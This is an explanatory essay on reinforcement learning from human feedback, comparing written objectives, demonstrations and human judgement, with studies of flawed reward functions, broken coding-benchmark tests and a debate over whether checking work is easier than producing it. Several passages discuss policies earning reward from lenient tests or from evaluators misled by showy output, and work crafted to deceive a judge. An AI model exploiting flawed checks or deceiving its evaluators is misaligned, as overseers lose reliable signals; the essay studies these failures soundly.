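# Judging behaviour instead of specifying it: when human evaluation gives a reliable training signal and when it does not

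## What is the difference between specifying, demonstrating and evaluating behaviour?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems in which people judge samples of a system's behaviour and an algorithm adjusts the system towards the behaviour they preferred. Its early uses were mostly in control problems such as simulated robots, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF emerged mainly as a way to solve "hard-to-specify problems", tasks for which people struggle to write a rule that defines success. The method assumes that people make fewer mistakes when they judge behaviour in front of them than when they write down in advance what they want. Testing this assumption requires first distinguishing the ways a person can convey a task.

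### Three ways to convey a backflip

Suppose someone wants a simulated robot to do a backflip. The *intended task* is what that person wants done, whether or not anyone has written it down. In this case, it might be a full backward turn that ends upright and looks reasonably graceful.

One option is to write an *explicit objective*, meaning a rule, formula or program, fixed in advance, that scores any behaviour without asking a person. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI did this for Hopper, a simulated robot with a single leg, and published the formula in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). In slightly tidied form it reads:

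$$\text{reward} = \text{backroll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{vel\_act} + 0.05\,\text{backslide})$$

Here "backroll" is the speed at which the body rotates backwards, "height" is how high the body is, "vel_act" multiplies each motor's action by the speed of its joint, and "backslide" is the speed of travel backwards. Because backroll multiplies everything else, a robot that jumps high without rotating gets no reward. The formula has no term for landing or grace. It presumably works anyway because a robot that has fallen over cannot keep rotating.

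A *demonstration* is a person performing the task so that the system can imitate it. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to reproduce a 1.75-second clip of a backflip. At every step the humanoid earned a reward for how closely it matched the clip, with 65% of the weight on the orientation of the joints, 15% on the position of the hands and feet, and 10% each on the body's centre of mass and the speed of the joints. The researchers still had to write that formula, but because it measures likeness to a recording, they could reuse it for cartwheels, kicks and walking by swapping the clip. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) describe two other ways to use demonstrations in their survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions directly, while inverse reinforcement learning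 works out which rewards the demonstrator appears to be pursuing and then trains the system on those.

Demonstration requires someone who can perform the behaviour in a body comparable to the system's. A person can't show a one-legged robot how to flip by doing a flip themselves. Animation can get around this limit, because an animator can depict movements that no person can perform. In *ZEST*, Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Spot, a four-legged robot, on an animation, and the physical robot performed continuous backflips. Calling an animation a "demonstration" does stretch the word somewhat.

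The remaining option is *evaluation*, in which a person judges behaviour the system has already produced. For a backflip, the person watches and judges attempts, without having to write the formula or perform the flip. The judgement may be a score, as in TAMER, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues survey, where the trainer's feedback on an action is negative, neutral or positive. It may also be a *pairwise comparison*, in which the person picks the better of two behaviours. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind the OpenAI post, because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that almost everyone who trains language models on preferences today uses pairwise rankings and treats ratings as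 secondary.

### Policy, reward function, reward model

All three routes shape a *policy*, the rule a trained system uses to choose what to do or say. A policy gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking each action $a$ in each state $s$. For the robot, the state includes joint angles and speeds, and an action is a command to the motors. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and an action is the next fragment of text.

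Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, and for that it needs a *reward function*: the function whose total the policy is trained to maximise. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the quantity to maximise is the expected sum

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one. The intended task appears nowhere in this expression. If the rewards track it, maximising them produces the intended behaviour; if they do not, the algorithm maximises them all the same.

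An explicit objective can serve directly as the reward function because a computer can quickly evaluate it millions of times. A person cannot work that fast, and reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues judged that having a human supply the reward throughout would take far too much human time. They therefore trained a *reward model*, a reward function learned from human judgements, and used it in place of the human's direct feedback during training. In their backflip experiment, this allowed less than an hour of a person's attention to guide about 70 hours of simulated practice.

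### The feedback loop

Their method keeps two neural networks, the policy and the reward model, and updates them through three processes:

1. The policy acts in the simulated environment. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The method selects pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, marks the two as equal, or says that they cannot be compared, in which case the pair drops out of the data.
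3. Supervised learning, the ordinary technique of fitting a network to labelled examples, fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

The processes run at the same time, so the person keeps seeing new behaviour as the policy improves. To use the person's time well, the researchers trained several reward models on different resamplings of the data and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. This method was crude and made the results worse on some tasks.

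Collecting comparisons repeatedly during training mattered more. When the researchers collected them only at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true objective. In the video game Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The early comparisons came from clumsy play and covered too little of what a more skilled policy would later do.

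The same scheme is used for language models, with answers instead of clips. Lambert gives three steps: training a model that can respond to users' questions, collecting people's preferences between answers and fitting a reward model to them, and then optimising the language model against the reward model. Developers now combine this with reinforcement learning on "verifiable rewards", where a program checks, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. That check is an explicit objective, so the training of a single model can use specification, evaluation and demonstrations (example answers to imitate).

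### From comparisons to rewards

A comparison is not a number, and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $R_A$ for the total reward that the reward model assigns to clip A and $R_B$ for the total it assigns to clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

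Only the difference between the totals matters. A difference of 0 means that people choose A 50% of the time, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

Training fits the model by searching for rewards that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model's reward for clip A is 1 higher than for clip B, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when they pick B. Picking B therefore moves the two rewards closer together or reverses their order. Over many comparisons, a clip that beats another 73 times in 100 ends up with a reward about 1 higher. Only differences between rewards affect the probabilities, so the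 zero point is arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues normalised the rewards to average zero.

The formula also assumes that people sometimes choose the worse clip, but that the chance of this approaches zero as the gap between the clips grows. Real evaluators make mistakes even in obvious cases, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the prediction from $P$ to $0.9P + 0.05$. With this correction, a reward difference of 3 implies a preference rate of about 91% instead of 95%, and the rate can never exceed 95%. The correction doesn't cover consistent mistakes, because an evaluator who reliably prefers the wrong clip produces data that look the same as those from an evaluator with a clear and correct preference.

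### Judging against specifying, judging against doing

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, built a research programme on this loop and stated the two assumptions behind it. The first is "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." It concerns whether a model with enough capacity and data can learn a concept that nobody has defined, much as image classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs.

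Assumption 2, which concerns the human side, is that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". The authors make an exception for tasks with only a few possible outcomes. Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question, for example, may take as much work as answering it. They add that the assumption holds again if the user also wants an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to check than to produce.

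Assumption 2 compares evaluating with *producing* the behaviour. It does not compare evaluating with writing an objective, although discussions of human feedback often slide from one to the other. There are two claims here:

- **Judging is easier than specifying.** A person can assess a backflip more easily than write a formula for one. OpenAI made this claim when it called the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify".
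- **Judging is easier than doing.** A person can assess a backflip more easily than perform one. This is Assumption 2, and it is also Lambert's point when he says of preference data that it is "far easier to judge than to generate". Zhang and colleagues report a case in its favour, an agent that ended up better at its task than the people who had trained it by feedback.

Judging a behaviour can be easier than specifying it without being easier than doing it, and the reverse is also possible. Most adults walk perfectly well, so judging a walk is not much easier than walking. Writing a reward for natural walking is harder. Peng and colleagues note that simple objectives such as forward progress often produce lopsided gaits and stray limb movements, which anyone can see are wrong.

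In Go, by contrast, the objective is easy to specify but individual moves are hard to judge, even for experts. The rules determine who has won, so a short program can specify the objective exactly, though learning to play well takes years. Leike and colleagues cite Move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a move that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in the program's favour. A panel rating each move as it was played would probably have given it a low rating. So even if an experiment shows that people judge a behaviour better than they perform it, writing a rule might work better still.

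### Less effort or fewer errors

"Easier" also has two meanings. Leike and colleagues explain it in terms of labour, effort or the number of insights required, so judging is easier if it takes a person less time or expertise. It can also mean that people make fewer errors, measured against the intended task. The two often go together, but a hasty verdict takes almost no effort and may well be wrong.

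A reliable reward signal depends on accurate judgements. Making judgements easier helps only indirectly, because evaluators can then provide more of them, and random errors tend to average out in a large dataset. Suppose the true reward difference between two backflips is 1, so that careful evaluators prefer the better one 73% of the time. If one answer in ten is random, the rate falls to about 71%, and a model that doesn't account for the randomness fits a difference of 0.89. This is slightly too small, but it still ranks the better backflip higher. Now suppose that the camera hides the landing and a showy take-off misleads evaluators into preferring the *worse* backflip 73% of the time. The fitted difference is then −1. Another ten thousand comparisons from the same camera would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value, and training would push the policy towards showy take-offs.

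In the 2017 experiments, human comparisons of clips from the Atari game Qbert seem to have been quick to make but hard to get right. Christiano and colleagues trained some agents on comparisons from a simulated evaluator that always preferred the clip with the higher game reward, and these agents eventually came close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. Agents trained on comparisons from human contractors never learned to beat the first level. Across the experiments, the contractors took only three to five seconds on an average comparison, so effort was hardly the obstacle. The researchers suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch.

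## How often do people get a written objective wrong?

Showing that people make fewer errors when they judge behaviour than when they specify it requires an error rate for specifying. Few researchers have measured one, partly because few have to write objectives. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most work in the field reports results on established benchmarks, which already include reward functions. Researchers who have counted errors found that they are common. About half of the reward functions in one controlled study were wrong, and seven of nine published reward functions for driving failed a simple test. These figures can't be averaged because they come from different kinds of tasks and use different definitions of "wrong".

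### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners. Of these, 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error, which means writing a formula, training an agent on it, looking at the result and adjusting the formula. The researchers then watched 30 people go through this process.

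The task was Hungry Thirsty, a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. On each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent's score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. A good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back to the water.

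Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. They had an hour to train as many agents as they could, and would earn a $10 bonus if their agent finished in the top ten. They knew that the researchers would score the agent 1 for every step it was fed and 0 for the rest. Using that score as the reward would have been a correct answer, and any of the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties to guide the agent, a practice called reward shaping.

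To check the submissions, Booth and colleagues computed near-optimal behaviour under each reward function and compared its score with the best achievable, so that any failure could be attributed to the reward function rather than the learning algorithm. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions (83%) produced the right behaviour, but only 14 (47%) did when the corners were opposite.

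"Expert" is used loosely here. The group consisted of one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates, and passing one in-depth course was enough to qualify. But the task was also easy, since they had only four numbers to choose and somebody else had already defined the goal. The 53% measures how often people spoil a known goal while trying to make it easier to learn, not how often they would fail if they simply tried to write the goal down, which would have been trivial in this case.

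### Why scoring each step goes wrong

Most of the experts (83%) chose their reward values by ranking the four states. One reasoned that being fed and not thirsty is best and should get 1, while being hungry and thirsty is worst and should get −1. This participant also considered avoiding thirst more important than avoiding hunger. Their final rewards were 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being fed but thirsty. Under that reward function, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever.

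The ranking is sensible, but a reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time, so a mediocre state that the agent can stay in indefinitely may earn more total reward than a good one that takes many steps to reach. For example, suppose the reward is 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for the other two states. Food is six steps from the water.

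- **Staying at the water.** The agent drinks on every step. Even if thirst can strike while it drinks, it is free of thirst 90% of the time, so it earns at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 a step.
- **The intended cycle.** The agent walks six steps to the food (6 × 0.9 = 5.4), eats for about ten steps before thirst strikes (10 × 1 = 10) and walks six steps back while thirsty (0). That makes 15.4 over 22 steps, or 0.70 a step.

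The second figure overstates what the cycle earns, because it assumes that the agent never becomes thirsty on the way to the food. If the agent can become thirsty there and have to turn back, the cycle earns only about 0.60. Staying at the water earns more in either case, even though the agent never eats.

Lowering the 0.9 helps, but how far to lower it depends on the map. At 0.7, if the agent can become thirsty at any time, the cycle earns about 0.65 a step when food is three steps away, slightly more than the 0.63 for staying put. When food is six steps away, the cycle earns about 0.53, which is less than staying put. The same four numbers therefore encode the task on one map but not on another, as Booth and colleagues found when they moved the food to the opposite corner.

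Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards adding up. One of them explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent linger at the water. Yet the reward function that Booth and colleagues report for this person still gave 0.5 for that state and failed when food and water were far apart, so recognising the problem was evidently not enough to choose rewards that avoided it.

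Booth and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback also rewarded each action on its immediate merits, without considering how the rewards would add up. So replacing the formula with a person who scores every step would not by itself remove this error. The system would also have to treat the scores as something other than quantities to be summed.

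### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

A reward function can encode the task correctly and still be *overfitted*, Booth and colleagues' term for one that works well with the algorithm and settings its designer used but worse than an alternative across a wider range of them. They ranked 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty by how well a standard algorithm learned from each, first with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Changing the algorithm could matter just as much. One reward function led to 232,055 fed steps during training with DDQN and 107 with A2C.

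Of the 30 participants, 22 had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid at least on the easy maps, and 15 of those 22 (68%) had overfitted. The criterion was fairly lenient. Participants counted as overfitting if a reward function they had discarded beat their final one by 20,000 fed steps, out of a million training steps, with any one of three standard algorithms. Some gaps were far larger. One participant dropped a reward function that yielded 138,092 fed steps with DDQN and submitted one that yielded 1,031.

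This makes trial and error a weaker safeguard. When an agent learns well, the designer has tested the formula with only one algorithm and one group of settings, and the success may have little to do with the formula.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

A laboratory exercise might exaggerate the problem, since researchers presumably take more care over work they publish. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 papers on training driving policies by reinforcement learning, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals. They examined ten in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors, and applied eight "sanity checks" to the reward functions.

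One check compares a drive in which the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Any reasonable person would prefer the car to stay parked. Nine of the ten reward functions contained enough information to compute the total reward for both drives, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher total. Presumably the rewards for progress before the collision outweighed the penalty for it.

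The two that passed might still tolerate far too many crashes, so Knox and colleagues also calculated how much risk each reward function accepts. Let $G$ be the total reward for a drive. There is some probability $p$ of arriving safely at which a reward function is indifferent between parking and setting off:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashes})$$

At that point the car completes $p/(1-p)$ trips for every crash, and each crash adds another half trip, so the accepted distance per crash is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right)$ times the length of a trip. In an invented example, a 10-kilometre trip earns 10 on arrival and −10 in a crash, while staying parked earns 0. Driving and staying parked then have equal expected value at $p = 0.5$, which means one crash every 15 kilometres. Even a total of −1,000 for the crash raises the figure to only 1,005 kilometres.

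None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The most cautious of them would score driving above parking even for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that teenager. Eight of the nine remain after excluding one from a racing video game, where real-world standards hardly apply.

One argument for a lenient crash penalty is that under a harsh one, an agent that can't yet drive may learn that never moving is safest, and so never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this is a problem but reject the solution, because a designer can define the true penalty first and then start training with a smaller one that grows to full size as the driving improves. The papers they studied mixed temporary aids to learning with the actual goal. At least 13 of the 19 used shaping rewards, such as rewards for keeping to the centre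 of the lane or for not changing lanes. Rewarding a car for not changing lanes gives it a reason to stay in its lane even when a pedestrian nearby is behaving erratically.

Researchers behind eight of the papers described their design process to Knox and colleagues, and all of them had used trial and error. That may be why Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes, such as a car that circles endlessly to collect rewards for progress. A designer who sees a car going in circles will fix the formula, but an excessive tolerance for crashes is much harder to notice by watching, particularly while the car still drives badly for other reasons.

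The sample is small, with nine reward functions from one field, and they were written for research prototypes rather than products. Still, a very easy human judgement, that a parked car is better than a crashed one, was enough to reveal errors that the designers' own testing and peer review had missed.

### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Knox and colleagues judged, subjectively by their own admission, that all ten of the reward functions they examined closely also lacked something that matters in driving, such as fuel consumption, obeying the law, passenger comfort or effects on other road users. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, even a small omission can do unlimited harm.

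Their model describes the world by $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the possible states $s$ must satisfy a constraint $C(s) \le 0$. A machine is given an objective that includes only $J < L$ of the attributes, and it maximises that objective.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The objective includes only the first two because they are easier to measure. Suppose that the values can't fall below zero and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement,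 utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. The system continues because the objective can still increase. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, the other two at zero and a utility of about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

The first theorem is that full optimisation drives the omitted attributes to their minimum. If diversity were still above zero, the system could give up a little more of it and spend the freed resources on revenue, so it would not yet have maximised its objective. The second theorem is that, for any level of utility, however low, full optimisation will drive utility to that level or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

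The second theorem holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns typically have this effect, because each further unit of revenue is worth less or requires a greater sacrifice of everything else. Two other assumptions are important. The first is that omitted attributes compete with the mentioned ones, so the model excludes any attribute that can be preserved without sacrifice or that improves along with the objective. The second is that the machine optimises to the limit. In the example, a weaker optimiser that stopped halfway would have greatly benefited its designers.

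The theorem explains why an incomplete objective can look fine for a while, and even deliver real gains, before more optimisation makes things worse. It doesn't predict that every incomplete objective ends in disaster, because real systems stop short of the limit and real attributes have lower bounds.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered two ways to avoid the problem. One is to keep every unmentioned attribute constant, which is hard when the list is long and partly unknown. The other is to let a person revise the objective at regular intervals, so that it always refers to the attributes that matter most in the current state. Each stage then brings an improvement, provided that the machine wastes no resources, changes the world slowly relative to the person's reactions, and does not interfere with the revisions. The improvements continue until the most important attributes left out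 matter as much as those included. This supports revising the objective during training, but not specifically learning it from human judgements. The theorem also applies to a reward model learned from comparisons if that model ignores something people value.

### Software tests as written objectives

Automated tests, which run a program and check the result, sometimes accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones. Developers use these tests both to measure language models and to train them. Objectives seem easier to specify in programming, because programmers already write them explicitly as tests.

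SWE-bench is a benchmark that tests whether a model can fix reported problems from open-source projects. It scores each fix with tests taken from the original human solution. In 2024, OpenAI tried to filter out bad tests by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

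In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had requested. In one of these, the original programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The tests covered all three, but the problem description mentioned only one.

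The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a model kept failing them. Nobody audited the rest of the benchmark's 500 problems, but the 82 found to be faulty are about 16% of the total. That is high for a collection in which three engineers had already screened each problem for this kind of mistake.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision counted 200 bad tasks, and engineers counted 249 in a separate review. Most of these tasks again had tests that were too strict or enforced unstated requirements, but others had tests that covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix would pass. The engineers named low coverage as the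 main issue in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the share that the agents found.

Overly strict tests make a model look worse than it is, but lenient tests are the greater danger in training because they give the policy full reward for unfinished work. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, had an agent built on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then examined 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was fit to merge into the project's code. Of these four, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not correctly implement the core function. The staff estimated that passing submissions needed another 26 minutes of human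 work on average, for tasks that had originally taken people 1.3 hours.

Four passing submissions is a small sample, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), addressed both weaknesses. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of their objections concerned style and project conventions, but others were that the patch broke other code or did not solve the problem.

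The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the models had one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. These limits matter less for judging the tests as an objective, because the tests gave full marks to code that the projects' maintainers did not want.

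METR also checked whether the tests were too strict. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, across 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. This is consistent with OpenAI's much higher figure because the two checks were different. OpenAI looked at whether the tests could reject a correct solution, on problems chosen because a strong model often failed them, while METR looked at whether the tests had actually rejected one, in a small sample of mostly wrong patches.

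All of these comparisons treat human review as the standard, and METR measured how consistent that standard was. It gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and they accepted 68%. They worked without their usual automated checks and on old versions of the code, which may explain some of the rejections. They also objected mostly to finishing touches, since they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptance. METR therefore repeated the comparison, counting any patch that met this laxer threshold as a pass, and the models still scored roughly half as high as they had on the tests.

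## Why might judging behaviour be easier, and do the arguments hold?

People often get written objectives wrong, but it doesn't follow that they judge behaviour any better. Supporters of human feedback have several reasons to expect that they do. The reasons from philosophy, law and economics are about the difficulty of writing things down, and they give the claim some support. The best-known reason, from the theory of computation, is about the difficulty of finding an answer, which has little to do with writing objectives.

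### Knowing more than one can say

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge tacit. Most people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd but can't say how they do it. Similarly, someone who wants a graceful backflip recognises grace when they see it, but the formula for Hopper, the one-legged robot, has no term for grace.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) describes an "aesthetic" gap of this kind. People can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to explain what makes it brilliant, let alone reproduce it. Such tacit knowledge is therefore a reason to think that judging is easier than both specifying and doing.

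Tacit knowledge explains why a formula leaves things out, but not why human judgement should be correct. People are good at recognising faces, presumably because they have had a lifetime of practice and soon find out when they are wrong. Few have had similar practice at predicting whether a car will crash within a month. Tacit knowledge also includes skills such as riding a bicycle, which people can perform but not describe, and for these skills the argument supports demonstration at least as much as evaluation.

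### Covering every case, or only the cases that arise

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a ban on driving above 90 kilometres an hour, from standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed how they differ in timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, for the case in front of it. An explicit objective resembles a rule, and human evaluation resembles a standard.

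Someone who judges behaviour after it happens can ignore most possible cases, because they never happen. If twenty yes-or-no facts bear on whether a manoeuvre is acceptable (rain, a cyclist ahead, a solid line and so on), they combine in 1,048,576 ways. A formula has to give a sensible score for every combination, whereas someone who reviews 5,000 manoeuvres has to consider at most 5,000 combinations.

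Economists have long made a similar point about contracts, which never cover everything that might happen. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the theorem on omitted attributes, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield applied it to reward functions in 2018. Suppose a firm pays a worker to carry boxes across a room and there is a vase in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract never mentions vases, because custom and common sense supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes has nothing else to guide it. But a person who sees the robot knock over the vase can give that run a lower rating without having thought about vases beforehand.

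However, evaluators can only judge behaviour they see. If a robot breaks a vase in one of every 10,000 runs and evaluators watch 1,000 runs, they have about a 90% chance of never seeing it happen. Someone who thought of vases while writing a specification would have covered the case from the start.

Kaplow's analysis also contains an argument for rules. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work to apply, so rules save work overall when the same kind of conduct comes up often. Reinforcement learning needs so many verdicts that it is close to the worst case for case-by-case judgement. A reward model reduces the work roughly as precedent does in law, by turning verdicts on particular cases into something that applies to new ones. But it also loses part of the advantage of case-by-case judgement, because it must score cases that no person has considered. The reward model for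 the Pong agents that kept repeating the same volley had this problem.

### Leaving the causes to the algorithm

A judge of outcomes doesn't need to know which actions produced them. In Hungry Thirsty, the experts went wrong when they tried to put a value on each state. Someone comparing two complete episodes would only have to notice that the agent ate in one and stood at the water in the other. The learning algorithm would then have to work out how much each of the 200 steps contributed.

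A reward model learns which features to reward by elimination. A single comparison doesn't show which step made the winning clip better. If clips with a high jump keep winning against otherwise similar clips, the model assigns more reward to jumping, while features that appear equally often in winners and losers get no particular reward. This takes many comparisons, and the model can reward the wrong feature if two features always occur together.

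But a formula can score outcomes too, as the rules of Go and the researchers' own score for Hungry Thirsty do. So this is a good argument for scoring outcomes instead of intermediate steps, whether a person or a program does the scoring.

### Checking a solution and finding one

Sudoku illustrates the argument from computation. Checking a completed grid takes one pass over the rows, columns and boxes, but solving the puzzle may take a lot of trial and error.

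Computer scientists make this precise by asking how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, $n$. If it grows like $n^3$, a problem of size 100 takes a million steps. If it grows like $2^n$, the same problem takes about $10^{30}$ steps, too many for any computer to finish in practice. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of $n$. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check within the same kind of bound. For the question "can this Sudoku be completed?", the evidence is the completed grid. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the evidence and solve the problem itself. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

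*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the idea to reasoning in language models. A model that checks an argument only has to test whether the proposed chain of deductions is valid, while a model that produces one has to find a chain that leads from the premises to the conclusion.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the gap between judging and generating on an NP problem, finding Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. They trained a small language model to score real cycles above false ones. It did so on 99.3% of test examples, yet it couldn't generate a single correct cycle.

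The same network both judged routes and generated them. It could judge well but generate poorly because a route's score was based on how much more probable the route had become since training began. If training raises the probability of a correct cycle from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the cycle gets a high score, but the model will still almost never generate it. Razin and colleagues proved that this holds in general, so a model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to produce them.

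### Problems chosen because they are easy to check

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that a biased sample of problems makes checking answers seem easier than finding them. NP is by definition the class of problems whose answers are easy to check, so the claim that checking is easier than finding in NP is much weaker than the same claim about problems in general.

His counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints one word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

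Several people replied that this compares an easy case of writing with the hardest case of checking. Someone who asks for a program that halts, and can't tell whether the one they receive does, can ask for one that obviously halts. Another reply was that NP concerns checking an answer together with its evidence. If the writer has to supply a proof that the program halts, checking the proof is routine.

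Wentworth answered that someone producing an output can stay within what they understand, while the judge has to assess whatever arrives, including work made to deceive them. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) is mostly about tasks that are easy to check, but it gives secure code as an exception. Writing the code may be fairly straightforward, but showing that it has no vulnerabilities can take a full audit.

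Wentworth's opponents accepted that flaws are hard to find, but pointed out that they are usually easy to confirm once found. One of them had looked at entries to a contest for malicious programs that look innocent, and thought laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks after an explanation. Wentworth replied that if some flaws were too subtle for people to confirm, people would mostly not know about them, so the lack of examples proves little. That is a fair point, but it makes his claim hard to test. His opponents suggested a better test, which is to look for flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm.

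The dispute is part of a wider disagreement with Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons. Christiano holds that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every area of research and development. It took a genius to come up with general relativity, but it takes far less ability to see that the theory explains the observations. Building a fast computer chip is very hard, but testing one mostly means running programs on it.

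Wentworth replies that in many fields the hard part is knowing what to look at, which takes expertise. Anyone can check that a chair holds their weight, but they may not notice that the chair and the screen together keep their neck at a bad angle, or connect the later pain with the chair. People can easily get someone else to make a thing with the properties they can check, but those are rarely all the properties that matter to them. The properties they don't notice correspond to the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

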